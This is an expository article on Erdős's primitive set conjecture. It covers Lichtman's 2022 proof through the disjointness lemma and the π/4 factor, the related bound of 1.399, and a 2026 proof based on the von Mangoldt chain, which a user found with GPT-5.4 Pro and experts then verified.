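All these counterexamples depend on the prime 2. The computed sums for odd numbers decrease up to k = 20, and in 2022 Lichtman proposed the same inequality for sets Q of odd primes. In 2026, Alexeev and colleagues proved this *odd Banks–Martin conjecture*, which implies #1196. Their result also implies that f(N_k(Q)) never increases with k when every prime in Q is odd.

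## Lichtman's proof of the primitive set conjecture, 2022

The primitive set conjecture states that f(A) ≤ f(N_1) = 1.6366... for every primitive set A. Lichtman started on it in 2018, as an undergraduate working with Pomerance at Dartmouth College. After four years of attempts, he posted a proof in February 2022, and *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published it in 2023. In the paper's closing remarks, he proposed the odd Banks–Martin conjecture.

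In Quanta Magazine's *Graduate Student’s Side Project Proves Prime Number Conjecture* (2022), Sárközy says that a proof had seemed "beyond reach". By the time he proved the conjecture, Lichtman was a doctoral student at Oxford, where his adviser, James Maynard, had given him other problems. Maynard told Quanta Magazine that he knew about the side project but not that it was close to succeeding, whereas in an interview quoted in the University of Seville's *Erdös primitive set conjecture*, Lichtman says that Maynard had no idea he was working on it.

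The proof is elementary. It needs only Mertens' product theorem, explicit estimates that Rosser and Schoenfeld published in 1962, and a computer check of the first 10^8 odd primes. Lichtman recalls finding the main idea during a lockdown winter, after going back to Erdős's 1935 argument.

### Composite numbers close to a prime

Erdős's argument compares the weight of a with the density of L_a, the set of multiples ba in which every prime factor of b is at least P(a), the largest prime factor of a. To see exactly what it loses, write a composite number as a = m · P(a) and let

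u(a) = log m/log P(a), so that a = P(a)^(1+u(a)).

For a prime q, let μ(q) be e^γ log q times the product of 1 − 1/p over the primes p < q. By Mertens' theorem μ(q) tends to 1. In this notation, the identity behind Erdős's bound is

1/(a log a) = e^γ · d(L_a)/(μ(P(a)) · (1 + u(a))).

Erdős dropped the factor 1 + u(a). Keeping it halves the bound if every u(a) is at least 1, but barely improves it if u(a) is close to 0, as it is when a = 6p for a large prime p.

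For such numbers, Lichtman improved the other half of the argument, which uses only the fact that the densities of the disjoint sets L_a add up to at most 1. He showed that these densities add up to much less than 1 if u(a) is small for every member a of a primitive set.

The reason is that the prime factors of the multiples in L_a leave a gap. Let r be the second largest prime factor of a, counted with repetition, which is the largest prime factor of m. No number in L_a has a prime factor strictly between r and P(a), and this gap is wide when u(a) is small. Multiplying a by primes from the lower part of the gap gives numbers outside L_a, and Lichtman proved that these numbers are also outside L_a' for every other member a' of the primitive set.

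### The disjointness lemma

Fix a number v between 0 and 1. For a composite number a with second largest prime factor r, call a positive integer c *admissible* if every prime factor of c is at least r and less than r^(1/√v). The number c = 1 is always admissible.

**Lemma.** Let A be a primitive set of composite numbers with P(a)^(1+v) > a for every a in A. Then the sets L_ac, for all a in A and all c admissible for a, are pairwise disjoint.

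The condition on A means that u(a) < v, or equivalently m < P(a)^v. It implies that every prime factor of c is smaller than P(a), because

r^(1/√v) < r^(1/v) ≤ m^(1/v) < P(a).

The prime factors of ac in increasing order are therefore those of m, then those of c, then P(a).

Suppose an integer n belongs to both L_ac and L_a'c'. Then ac and a'c' are both products of the first few prime factors of n. We may assume that a'c' has no more prime factors than ac, so the list of prime factors of a'c' is the beginning of the list for ac. The list for a'c' can end in three places.

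- **Among the prime factors of m.** Then a'c' divides m, so a' divides a and is smaller than a. This is impossible in a primitive set.
- **At P(a).** Then a'c' = ac, and a and a' have the same largest prime factor. Let m' = a'/P(a'). After we remove the largest prime, m and m' are both products of the first few prime factors of the same number, so one divides the other. Hence one of a and a' divides the other, which forces a = a' and c = c'. (Lichtman's written proof passes over this case.)
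- **Among the prime factors of c.** Here the sizes of the primes give a contradiction, as follows.

In the last case, P(a') is the largest prime factor of a'c', so it is one of the prime factors of c. Therefore P(a') < r^(1/√v). All the prime factors of m come before P(a') in the list, so m'c' has a prime factor that is at least r. Let r' be the second largest prime factor of a'. If c' = 1, then r' ≥ r, and since u(a') < v,

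P(a') > r'^(1/v) ≥ r^(1/v) > r^(1/√v),

which is a contradiction. If c' > 1, the largest prime factor of c' is at least r and less than r'^(1/√v). Hence r' > r^(√v), and

P(a') > r'^(1/v) > r^(√v/v) = r^(1/√v),

which is again a contradiction.

The last line also explains the exponent. If we had allowed prime factors of c up to r^s, the same steps would give P(a') < r^s and P(a') > r^(1/(sv)). These contradict each other only if 1/(sv) ≥ s, which means s ≤ 1/√v. So 1/√v is the largest exponent for which the proof works.

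According to the University of Seville article, Lichtman said the hard part was finding the right definitions. Once he thought of sets such as the L_a as objects in their own right, and of L-primitive sets as those for which these sets are disjoint, it was natural to look for a result like the lemma. To prove it, he more or less had to define admissible multipliers as he did.

### A numerical case

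Quanta Magazine illustrates the idea with 618 = 2 · 3 · 103. Here m = 6, r = 3 and u(618) = log 6/log 103 = 0.387, so the lemma applies with v = 0.39. Since 1/√0.39 = 1.601 and 3^1.601 = 5.81, the admissible multipliers are the products of 3s and 5s.

Let A = {14, 618}. This set is primitive, and u(14) = log 2/log 7 = 0.356 is also below 0.39. For 14, r = 2 and 2^1.601 = 3.03, so the admissible multipliers are the products of 2s and 3s.

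According to the lemma, none of the sets L_14c and L_618c overlap. The numbers in L_14c have the form 2^i · 3^j · 7 · b, with i at least 1 and every prime factor of b at least 7. The numbers in L_618c have the form 2 · 3^i · 5^j · 103 · b, with i at least 1 and every prime factor of b at least 103. The numbers in L_618c are never divisible by 7, so the two families are disjoint.

If 7 were also admissible for 618, the sets would overlap, because 618 · 7 = 4326 = 2 · 3 · 7 · 103 belongs to L_42, and 42 = 14 · 3 is a product the lemma already uses for 14. Admitting 7 would require an exponent above log 7/log 3 = 1.771, so the lemma becomes false at v = 0.39 if we replace the exponent 1.601 with 1.78.

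The number 14 also shows why the set has to be primitive. Let p be a prime above 15,000. The set {14, 42p} is L-primitive, because 42p/14 = 3p has the prime factor 3, which is smaller than 7. L_14 and L_42p are therefore disjoint, and Erdős's argument applies to them. But 42p belongs to L_42, so the sets overlap once we allow the multiplier 3 for 14. The lemma excludes this case because it requires a primitive set, and 14 divides 42p.

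### The √v bound

When c is admissible for a, the largest prime factor of ac is still P(a). The set L_ac therefore consists of the numbers in L_a multiplied by c, and its density is d(L_a)/c. For 618, the sum of 1/c over all admissible c is

(1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ...)(1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + ...) = (3/2)(5/4) = 1.875.

So 618 accounts for 1.875 times the density of L_618 alone. For 14 the factor is 2 · (3/2) = 3, which raises the density from 0.019 to 0.057.

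In general the sum of 1/c is the product of 1/(1 − 1/p) over the primes p from r up to r^(1/√v). By Mertens' theorem, this is close to the ratio of the logarithms of the endpoints, which is 1/√v. The disjoint sets L_ac have total density at most 1, so

(1/√v) · Σ d(L_a) ≤ 1, approximately, and hence Σ d(L_a) ≤ √v, approximately.

The sets L_a can cover only about half of all integers if u(a) < 1/4 for every a in A, and only about a tenth if u(a) < 1/100 for every a in A.

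L-primitive sets satisfy no such bound. Bovey proved in 1977 that almost every integer n has about e^(−γ) v log log n prime factors p for which the product of all smaller prime factors of n is at most p^v. Multiplying the prime factors of almost any n in increasing order and stopping at such a p therefore gives a number a with u(a) ≤ v for which n belongs to L_a. Lichtman chose an L-primitive set from these numbers for which the sets L_a still cover almost all integers, however small v is. When v is close to 0, the factor 1 + u(a) is close to 1 and doesn't improve the bound. Lichtman used this to show that e^γ is the best bound for L-primitive sets of large numbers.

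To prove the conjecture, he needed the √v bound separately for each prime. Suppose p is not in A. Then every member of A_p, the part of A with least prime factor p, is composite. Its admissible multipliers have no prime factor below p, so all the sets L_ac lie inside L_p, the set of integers with least prime factor p. The total density of the L_a is therefore at most about √v · d(L_p). The same argument works for the members of A in L_n, for any n > 1 that is not in A.

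### The factor π/4

Members of A_p can have many different values of u(a). The √v bound keeps the density of members with small values low, and the factor 1/(1 + u(a)) reduces the weight of members with large values relative to their density. The question is which mixture of values gives the largest Erdős sum.

For now, we treat Mertens' estimates as exact and divide A_p into four groups. The √v bound limits the first group in the table to 1/4 of the density of L_p, the first two together to 1/2, the first three to 3/4, and all four to the whole density.

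| u(a) | Share of d(L_p) | Largest value of 1/(1 + u(a)) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/16 | 1/4 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.941 | 0.235 |
| 1/4 to 9/16 | 1/4 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 9/16 and above | 1/4 | 0.640 | 0.160 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.845 |

Since 1/(1 + u(a)) decreases down the table, moving density from a lower row to a higher one increases the total. Filling the rows from the top as far as the √v bound allows, as in the table, therefore gives the largest total, so f(A_p) is at most about 0.845 · e^γ d(L_p).

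Finer divisions give better bounds. In the limit, the share of the density with u(a) below v is √v, so the share between v and v + dv is dv/(2√v), and the factor becomes

∫ dv/(2√v (1 + v)), with v running from 0 to 1.

Substituting s = √v turns this into the integral of 1/(1 + s²) from 0 to 1, which is arctan 1 = π/4 = 0.785.... The worst case has no members with u(a) ≥ 1, because those with u(a) < 1 already account for all the density.

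A larger exponent in the lemma would have reduced this factor. The distribution is the worst that the √v bound permits, but the argument gives no example of a primitive set with this distribution.

In the letter quoted by the University of Seville article, Lichtman uses these two savings to explain why the primes have the largest sum. A set of composite numbers gives a saving either from replacing log a with log P(a) or from the extra disjoint sets. The primes give neither saving, since P(p) = p and the sets L_p already cover every integer greater than 1.

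### The odd primes

The estimates so far treat Mertens' theorem as exact, which is too inaccurate for small primes. For example, if r = 7 and r^(1/√v) = 11, then 7 is the only prime that can divide c. The sum of 1/c is 7/6 ≈ 1.167, whereas 1/√v ≈ 1.232.

Lichtman allowed for such errors by bounding μ. For an odd prime p, let m(p) be the smallest value of μ at any prime from p on, and let M(p) be an upper bound for μ(x) at all real x ≥ p, where μ(x) has the same definition as for primes. The √v bound then holds with an extra factor M(p)/m(p), and converting densities into weights costs another factor 1/m(p). Since e^γ d(L_p) equals μ(p)/(p log p), the result is

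f(A_p) ≤ b(p)/(p log p), where b(p) = (π/4) · M(p) · μ(p)/m(p)²,

for every primitive set A that does not contain p.

For p = 3, the smallest value of μ is μ(7) = 0.9242, the upper bound is 1.0011, and μ(3) = 0.9784. These values give b(3) = 0.9006, the largest value for any odd prime.

| p | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 23 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b(p) | 0.9006 | 0.8795 | 0.8507 | 0.8564 | 0.8327 | 0.8232 | 0.8090 |

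As p grows, b(p) tends to π/4. It is always below 0.901, so every odd prime is Erdős-strong.

This also removed the connection with prime number races. The Mertens condition that Lichtman and Pomerance had used amounts to μ(p) ≤ 1. When it fails, μ(p) exceeds 1 by at most 1/(2 log² p) for large p. The factor π/4 leaves a margin of nearly 10 percent even for p = 3, and the proof does not depend on the Riemann hypothesis or any other unproved assumption.

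The conjecture follows at once if 2 is in A. All other members of A are then odd, and adding up the bounds for the odd primes gives

f(A) ≤ 1/(2 log 2) + Σ 1/(p log p) = 0.7213 + 0.9153 = 1.6366, with the sum over all odd primes p.

### Sets that do not contain 2

If 2 is not in A, the proof must also bound the even members. Lichtman sorted all members by their least odd prime factor p, as he and Pomerance had done in their proof that f(A) < e^γ, but used the new bound for the odd members.

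Suppose first that A contains no power of 2. If A also contains none of the numbers p, 2p, 4p, 8p, ..., the members in the class of p have a total weight of at most

(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) · b(p)/(p log p) = 2b(p)/(p log p).

If A does contain one of these numbers, say 2^j · p, then it contains no other multiple of 2^j in this class. That number weighs at most 1/2^j times the weight of p. Without it, the members divisible by 2^j could have contributed up to 2b(p)/2^j times the weight of p, which is more because 2b(p) > 1, so the bound still holds.

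Adding over all odd primes gives

f(A) ≤ 2 · Σ b(p)/(p log p).

Lichtman found that the primes from 3 to 23 contribute 0.5463 to the sum on the right and that all larger primes contribute at most 0.2512. Hence f(A) ≤ 1.595.

A power of 2 in A only lowers this bound. If A contains 2^K with K ≥ 2, that element adds at most 0.721/2^K to the Erdős sum. But A then contains no other multiple of 2^K, which reduces the bound by 1.093/2^K for the primes up to 23 alone.

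So f(A) is below 1.60 for every primitive set that does not contain 2. This is less than 1.6366, the sum for the primes, which completes the proof. The primes are also the only primitive set that reaches the maximum. Any other set with the same sum would have to contain 2, and then each missing odd prime p would lower its sum by at least 9.9 percent of 1/(p log p).

The margin of about 0.04 is small compared with the corrections for small primes. If every b(p) were exactly π/4, the bound for sets without 2 would be 1.438 instead of 1.595. A weaker form of the argument, which divides A_p into only two groups at u(a) = 1/4, replaces π/4 with 0.9. With the same corrections, it gives a bound of about 1.83, which is too large. Maynard told Quanta Magazine that the final comparison was a "numerical moment of truth" and did not know whether luck had played a part.

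The factor π/4 also improved the bound for problem #1196, to (π/4)e^γ, or about 1.399.

### Why the prime 2 remained open

Lichtman's theorem does not settle whether 2 is Erdős-strong, that is, whether every primitive set of even numbers has an Erdős sum of at most 1/(2 log 2) ≈ 0.7213.

For sets of even numbers that do not contain 2, the same argument works with only the powers 2^k for k ≥ 1. The series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... sums to 1 instead of 2, so the bound is half of 1.595, just below 0.80. This improves on the earlier bound of e^γ/2 ≈ 0.891 but is still too large.

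The corrections for small primes are again the reason. If every b(p) were π/4, the bound would be 0.785 · 0.9153 = 0.719, just below the required 0.7213. But b(3) is 0.9006, and the prime 3 contributes about a third of the sum over the odd primes.

The conjecture did not require proving that 2 is Erdős-strong, because the odd and even members of a primitive set A without 2 cannot both reach their separate bounds. Those bounds, 0.915 for the odd members and 0.80 for the even ones, add up to 1.715, which is more than 1.6366. But the odd members can come close to 0.915 only if A contains most of the small odd primes, and A then contains none of those primes' even multiples. If A contains no odd primes, the bound for the odd members also falls to 0.80. Alexeev and colleagues proved in 2026, by a different method, that 2 is Erdős-strong.

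## The bound of 1.399 and where the question stood at the end of 2025

Erdős's argument of 1935 gives f(A) ≤ e^γ + o(1), or about 1.781, for primitive sets of numbers that are at least x. Nobody improved on this for 87 years. In his 2022 paper on the primitive set conjecture, Lichtman lowered the bound to

lim M(x) ≤ (π/4) · e^γ = 1.3988...,

where M(x) is again the supremum of the Erdős sums of these sets and π/4 is the saving from his disjointness lemma.

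### Deriving the bound

The saving is close to π/4 only when the primes involved are large, and requiring all members of A to be large does not guarantee that these primes are. The lemma multiplies a member a by primes from r upwards, where r is the second largest prime factor of a, and r can be small even when a is huge. For example, if a = 2^100 · 3p with p a large prime, then r = 3.

To get around this, Lichtman chose three large numbers: a threshold y for the primes, then a number k that depends on y, and finally a cutoff x that depends on both.

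First, he discarded the members of A with at most k prime factors. Each of the sets N_1, ..., N_k has a finite Erdős sum, so for fixed k the total weight of their elements above x tends to 0 as x grows. This step removes numbers such as 6p, for which Erdős's argument loses almost nothing. The remaining difficult members are products mp in which m has many prime factors and the prime p is larger than m.

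Every remaining member a has more than k prime factors. Let n be the product of its k smallest prime factors, counted with repetition. Then a lies in L_n, because its other prime factors are all at least P(n). Since n is a proper divisor of a, n is not in A. The sets L_n for n in N_k are disjoint and their densities d(L_n) add up to 1, so it is enough to bound the Erdős sum of each A_n, the set of members of A in L_n, by a multiple of d(L_n).

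Suppose that P(n) > y. If we remove the largest prime factor of a member of A_n, at least k prime factors remain, so the second largest is at least P(n). All the primes that the lemma uses are then greater than y, and the errors in Mertens' estimates are negligible. For any ε > 0 and large enough y, this gives

f(A_n) ≤ ((π/4) · e^γ + ε) · d(L_n).

If P(n) ≤ y, we have only the older bound f(A_n) < e^γ · d(L_n), but these groups are small. Every integer in such an L_n has at least k prime factors up to y. For fixed y and large k, such integers have density about 1.35 · log y/2^k, which tends to 0 as k grows. Lichtman used a slightly weaker estimate by Erdős and Sárközy, with (log y)² in place of log y. Adding the three parts and letting ε tend to 0 proves the bound.

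For y = 10^6 and k = 20, the groups with P(n) ≤ y have a total density of about 0.00002, and the factor for the other groups is below 1.41 by the explicit estimates of Rosser and Schoenfeld. But most of the weight of N_20 is on numbers around e^(e^20), which has about 211 million digits, and we can discard N_20 only when x is far larger than that. So the proof bounds the limit but gives almost no information about any x that one could write out.

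### L-primitive sets

In an L-primitive set (the L stands for "lexicographic"), no member lies in L_a for another member a. We can picture this condition with a family tree in which the parent of each n > 1 is n/P(n). L_a consists of a and all its descendants, so any two of these sets are either disjoint or nested. The ancestors of 30 are 6, 2 and 1, so an L-primitive set may contain both 10 and 30, but not both 6 and 30.

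Being L-primitive is a much weaker condition than being primitive. A primitive set has upper density at most 1/2, but Lichtman showed that the upper density of an L-primitive set can be arbitrarily close to 1. For a fixed h, the integers in (x/h, x] with a prime factor greater than h form an L-primitive set, because any descendant of such an integer a is at least a · P(a), which is greater than x. For large x, this set contains nearly all integers in the interval, so its share of the integers up to x is close to 1 − 1/h. Blocks of this kind can be joined as in Besicovitch's construction.

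Erdős's 1935 argument gives the upper bound e^γ + o(1) for L-primitive sets of large numbers too, and Lichtman proved that e^γ is the exact limit for these sets.

For the lower bound, he used the sets built with Bovey's theorem, in which every member satisfies a ≤ P(a)^(1+v) for a fixed small v, but the sets L_a still cover almost all integers. Each member is the product of the prime factors of a typical large integer n, taken in increasing order up to the largest prime factor p for which the product of the earlier ones is at most p^v. For example, if v = 1/2 and n = 2 · 5 · 101 · 103, we stop at 101 because 2 · 5 is less than √101 but 2 · 5 · 101 is greater than √103, so a = 1010.

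Let B be such a set built from integers n beyond some huge bound. Its members are large too, because the number of suitable primes p grows with n and a is divisible by all of them. The densities d(L_a) add up to 1, and each member weighs at least about e^γ · d(L_a)/(1 + v), so

f(B) ≥ e^γ/(1 + v) − o(1),

and v can be as small as we like.

If small members are allowed, the supremum for L-primitive sets is about 1.806, compared with 1.6366 for primitive sets. The primitive set conjecture is therefore false for L-primitive sets, and so is the analogue of #1196. A proof that uses only the largest prime factor, as Erdős's does, cannot give a bound below e^γ.

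The same obstacle affected the conjecture about infinite divisibility chains. Let A be a set with upper log log density Δ > 0. Lichtman proved that A contains an infinite chain in which each term is an ancestor of the next. For infinitely many y, this chain has at least about (Δ/e^γ) log log y terms up to y. He believed that this constant, 0.561Δ, is the best possible for chains of ancestors, but could not prove it. For finite chains under ordinary divisibility, splitting A into primitive layers and applying the new bound gives about 0.715Δ · log log y terms.

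### How much room the method left

The Erdős sum of a set of large composite numbers a = m · P(a) depends on how much of the total density belongs to members with small u(a) = log m/log P(a).

The table's first column of shares shows what L-primitive sets can reach, and the second shows Lichtman's upper bound of √v for primitive sets. The third shows the actual shares for N_k when k is large. These follow from the Dickman distribution in the proof by Gorodetsky and colleagues, and they equal e^(−γ)v for v up to 1.

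| Share of density with u(a) below v | L-primitive sets | Bound for primitive sets | N_k, large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1/16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.035 |
| v = 1/4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.140 |
| v = 9/16 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.316 |
| v = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.561 |
| Limit or bound for the Erdős sum | 1.781 | 1.399 | 1 |

The bound allows primitive sets far more density at small u(a) than the sets N_k have. Some of this excess might come from the exponent 1/√v in the disjointness lemma, but there is a limit to what a larger exponent could achieve. Even with an exponent of 1/v, which the example {14, 618} already rules out, the share would be at most v and the saving would be

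∫ dv/(1 + v) = log 2, with v running from 0 to 1.

The bound would then be e^γ · log 2, or about 1.235, which is still above 1.

The method also bounds the share for each v separately, but the same primitive set might not attain both the largest share below v = 1/16 and the largest share below v = 1/4. So even knowing the exact maximum share for every v might not be enough to prove #1196.

Lichtman had an idea for using more information. His lemma starts from a primitive set and produces a larger L-primitive set, consisting of the products ac with admissible multipliers c. This brings in the second largest prime factor of a. In the online discussion of #1196, he wrote that he had long thought of iterating this step to get a nested sequence of L-primitive sets, which would capture the k largest prime factors. (This k is unrelated to the k in the proof above.)

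Iterating the step leads to an optimisation problem over k-dimensional integrals. Lichtman's published proof solves the case k = 1, which is easy because the worst case has as much density as possible at the smallest values of the single variable u. With more primes p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ ≥ ..., the weight depends on several ratios, such as log p₂/log p₁ and log p₃/log p₂, so there is no single order in which to fill up the density, and restricting one ratio can affect what is possible for another.

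Lichtman found the general problem "quite complicated". He had periodically asked Noam Brown at OpenAI about it, and more recently Freddie Manners at Google DeepMind. He reported "some mixed results for small k" but gave no details. The best published bound remained 1.399.

### What the odd Banks–Martin conjecture would give

Another possible route to #1196, which did not involve improving the lemma, was to prove the odd Banks–Martin conjecture. For a set Q of odd primes, consider the primitive sets whose members each have at least k prime factors, all from Q. The conjecture says that N_k(Q) has the largest Erdős sum among these sets. Lichtman noted in his 2022 paper that the conjecture implies #1196 but left the proof of this implication to the reader. Alexeev and colleagues later wrote it out.

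If A is a primitive set of numbers that are at least x, and k is fixed, we can discard the members with fewer than k odd prime factors, however many factors of 2 they have. The reciprocals of such numbers between e^(e^(m−1)) and e^(e^m) add up to at most a constant times m^(k−1), because the reciprocals of the powers of 2 have sum 2 and those of the primes up to e^(e^m) have a sum of about m. Dividing by log n, which is at least e^(m−1), leaves a total weight of order m^(k−1)/e^m. The sum of these bounds over all m from about log log x onwards tends to 0 as x grows.

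Now sort the remaining members by the exact power of 2 that divides them. Those divisible by 2^j but not by 2^(j+1) have the form 2^j · b, where the odd numbers b form a primitive set A_j and have at least k prime factors each. Let Q be the set of all odd primes. Since 2^j · b weighs at most 1/2^j times as much as b, the conjecture gives

f(A) ≤ Σ f(A_j)/2^j + o(1) ≤ (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) · f(N_k(Q)) + o(1) = 2 · f(N_k(Q)) + o(1).

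Lichtman had proved in his paper on almost primes that f(N_k(Q)) tends to 1/2 as k grows, so choosing k large and then x large enough makes the bound as close to 1 as we like.

This argument ignores divisibility between members with different powers of 2. For instance, it treats the pair 3 and 10 like the pair 3 and 6, although a primitive set can contain both 3 and 10 but not both 3 and 6. This loses nothing in the limit of large k, because the sets N_k have half their weight on odd numbers, a quarter on numbers divisible by 2 but not 4, and so on.

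Lichtman's theorem that every odd prime is Erdős-strong proves the odd Banks–Martin conjecture only for k = 1. In that case N_1(Q) is the set of odd primes, whose Erdős sum is 0.9153, and the argument gives a bound of 1.831, which is worse than Erdős's bound of e^γ. A proof for k = 2 would have been useful, since the odd members of N_2 have an Erdős sum of about 0.62, which would give a bound of about 1.24. The 2013 theorem of Banks and Martin covers every k, but only for sparse sets of primes, and the set of all odd primes is not sparse enough.

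### The analogous problem for real numbers

In 1948 Erdős asked whether his and Behrend's theorems of 1935 extend from integers to real numbers. Let A be an infinite set of real numbers greater than 1 such that

|nα − β| ≥ 1 for all distinct α and β in A and all positive integers n.

In other words, no member comes within distance 1 of a multiple of another. A set of integers satisfies this condition exactly when it is primitive. Erdős asked whether the sum of 1/(α log α) over A must converge, and whether the sum of 1/α over the members up to x must be o(log x). These questions are problem #143 on Bloom's site. In a paper published in 1997, shortly after his death, Erdős offered $500 for settling what he called an "annoying diophantine problem".

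Koukoulopoulos, Lamzouri and Lichtman proved in *Erdős's integer dilation approximation problem and GCD graphs* (2025) that the sum of 1/α is o(log x). They built on a method that Haight used in 1988 for sets in which the ratio of any two members is irrational.

Haight's method places an interval of length 1 around every positive multiple of each number in a finite subset of A. By assumption, the intervals of length 1 around the other members of A cannot overlap these intervals. If the intervals around the multiples cover almost the whole positive real line, little room is left for the rest of A. The intervals around the multiples of a member α cover a fraction 1/α of the line. When α/β is irrational for members α and β, the parts they cover behave like independent events, so a finite subset with a large enough sum of reciprocals covers almost the whole line.

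When α/β is a fraction with a small numerator and denominator, the two parts can overlap much more. Koukoulopoulos and colleagues therefore used only the multiples nα in which every prime factor of n is greater than α, an idea they took from Erdős's 1935 proof. By Mertens' product theorem, α then covers a share of about 1/(e^γ α log α), just as in Erdős's bound. If α = a/q and β = b/r are fractions in lowest terms, these smaller parts can overlap too much only if gcd(a, b) · gcd(q, r) is large.

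To handle sets that contain many such pairs, the authors adapted the method of *GCD graphs*, which Koukoulopoulos and Maynard had introduced to prove the Duffin–Schaeffer conjecture on approximating real numbers by fractions. The method shows that if many pairs have large common factors, then many of them share the same few factors. This gives A enough structure for a generalised form of Behrend's bound to apply. The saving from this bound exactly makes up for a loss elsewhere in the proof, which the authors call "a small miracle".

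They did not prove that the sum of 1/(α log α) converges, though they saw some hope of doing so when A consists of fractions with squarefree numerators. Even the analogue of Erdős's 1935 theorem was therefore missing for real numbers, so, unlike in #1196, there was no bound whose constant one could try to improve.

### The end of 2025

On 7 December 2025, Erdős Problems still listed #143 as open. Seven problems on the site had the tag "primitive sets", and the question about primitive sets of large numbers was not among them.

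Lichtman's results on the sets N_k and on primitive sets in general had shown that the limit of M(x) lies between 1 and 1.399. The upper bound had closed just under half of the gap between 1 and e^γ. Nobody had found primitive sets of arbitrarily large numbers whose sums stayed above 1 by a fixed amount.

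## The proof of April 2026

Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, settled the question on 13 April 2026 by giving it to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he was trying Erdős problems on the model and did not know this one's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reported that the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up as a paper. Price sent the result to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who alerted specialists. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, shortened the proof, and the company Math Inc. used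 its program Gauss to write a version in Lean, which verified the proof.

Alexeev and colleagues state the result with a rate of convergence:

f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x) for every primitive set A contained in [x, ∞).

Since the sums f(N_k) tend to 1, the limit of M(x) is 1. The proof follows a random path from large numbers down to 1 and uses the fact that such a path meets a primitive set at most once.

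### The von Mangoldt chain

The *von Mangoldt function* Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power p, p², p³, ... of a prime p, and 0 for every other q. Its basic property is that

Σ Λ(q) = log n, taken over all divisors q of n.

To see this, suppose that a prime p divides n exactly v times. The divisors p, p², ..., p^v together contribute v log p to the sum, and adding these amounts over all primes gives log n. For n = 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12, while 1, 6 and 12 contribute nothing.

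Dividing the identity by log n gives probabilities that add up to 1. The *von Mangoldt chain* is the random process that moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n and continues in this way until it reaches 1. It is a *Markov chain*, which means that each step depends only on the current number.

From 12, the process moves to 6 with probability log 2/log 12 = 0.279, to 4 with probability log 3/log 12 = 0.442, and to 3 with probability 0.279. The move to 3 removes the factor 4 in one step. The process can take five routes from 12 to 1.

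| Route | Probability |
|---|---|
| 12 → 3 → 1 | 0.279 |
| 12 → 4 → 1 | 0.221 |
| 12 → 4 → 2 → 1 | 0.221 |
| 12 → 6 → 2 → 1 | 0.171 |
| 12 → 6 → 3 → 1 | 0.108 |

As Tao notes in a blog post of May 2026, the process tends to remove the largest prime factor first, but does not always do so. If n = 6p, where p is a prime near one million, the first step removes p with probability 0.885.

Each route, read from right to left, is a divisibility chain, so it contains at most one member of any primitive set. For example, the process started at 12 passes through 3 with probability 0.387 and through 4 with probability 0.442. It never passes through both 3 and 4, so it meets the primitive set {3, 4} with probability 0.829. Only the route through 6 and 2 misses the set.

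For any starting point and any primitive set A, the probabilities of passing through the individual members of A add up to at most 1. This is the only place where the proof uses the assumption that A is primitive.

### Starting from many numbers

A process that starts at 12 only reaches divisors of 12. To bound f(A), we need to start from many numbers at once.

Suppose first that A is finite, and choose a cutoff X above all its members. Give each integer n from x to X a *starting mass* b(n) ≥ 0. This mass moves down through the divisors of n according to the probabilities above, so a number m passes on the fraction Λ(q)/log m of its mass to m/q. Let h(n) be the total mass that passes through n, including any that starts there, and let B be the sum of all the starting masses. No part of the mass passes through more than one member of A, so

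Σ h(a) ≤ B, taken over all members a of A.

If we can choose the starting masses so that h(n) = 1/(n log n) for every n from x to X, then the left side is f(A), so f(A) ≤ B. The theorem then follows if B is at most 1 + O(1/log x).

The mass at n consists of its starting mass and whatever arrives from its multiples. If a multiple nq has mass 1/(nq log(nq)), it passes on the fraction Λ(q)/log(nq) to n. In total, n receives

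I(n) = Σ Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)), with q running from 2 to X/n.

We set b(n) = 1/(n log n) − I(n). Numbers above X/2 have no proper multiples up to X, so they start with all their required mass. We then work down through the smaller numbers, giving each the part of its required mass that I(n) does not supply.

For example, let X = 24. The number 6 should have mass 1/(6 log 6) = 0.0930. It receives 0.0094 from 12, 0.0073 from 18 and 0.0029 from 24, so its starting mass is 0.0735.

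This choice works only if b(n) is never negative, that is, if no number receives more than 1/(n log n) from its multiples.

### What a number receives from its multiples

By Mertens' theorem for the sum of (log p)/p, the sum of Λ(q)/q over q ≤ t is log t + O(1), since higher prime powers add only a bounded amount. On average, then, Λ(q)/q behaves like 1/q. Replacing the sum by an integral gives, for n ≥ 1 and y ≥ 2,

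Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) = 1/log(ny) + O(1/log²(ny)), taken over all q ≥ y.

The main term is the integral of 1/(t log²(nt)) from y to infinity. Suppose that the sum of Λ(q)/q over q up to t is always within C of log t. Since 1/log²(nt) decreases as t grows, the error is then at most 2C/log²(ny), by summation by parts.

Taking y = 2 and dividing by n, we find that without a cutoff, a number n ≥ 2 would receive

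1/(n log n) + O(1/(n log² n)).

The process therefore almost preserves the weight 1/(n log n). The relative error is of order 1/log n.

Mertens' theorem does not determine the sign of this error. For that, we can use the identity

1/log² m = ∫ u m^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to infinity.

Applying it with m = nq and adding over all q gives

Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) = ∫ u n^(−u) · (Σ Λ(q)/q^(1+u)) du.

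Differentiating log ζ(t) = P(t) + P(2t)/2 + P(3t)/3 + ... shows that the sum in brackets is −ζ'(1 + u)/ζ(1 + u). If this sum is at most 1/u, the whole expression is at most the integral of n^(−u), which is 1/log n. This is the bound we need, and the cutoff only reduces what n receives.

It remains to prove that −ζ'(1 + u)/ζ(1 + u) ≤ 1/u, or equivalently that u · ζ(1 + u) never decreases as u grows. A standard integral for the zeta function gives

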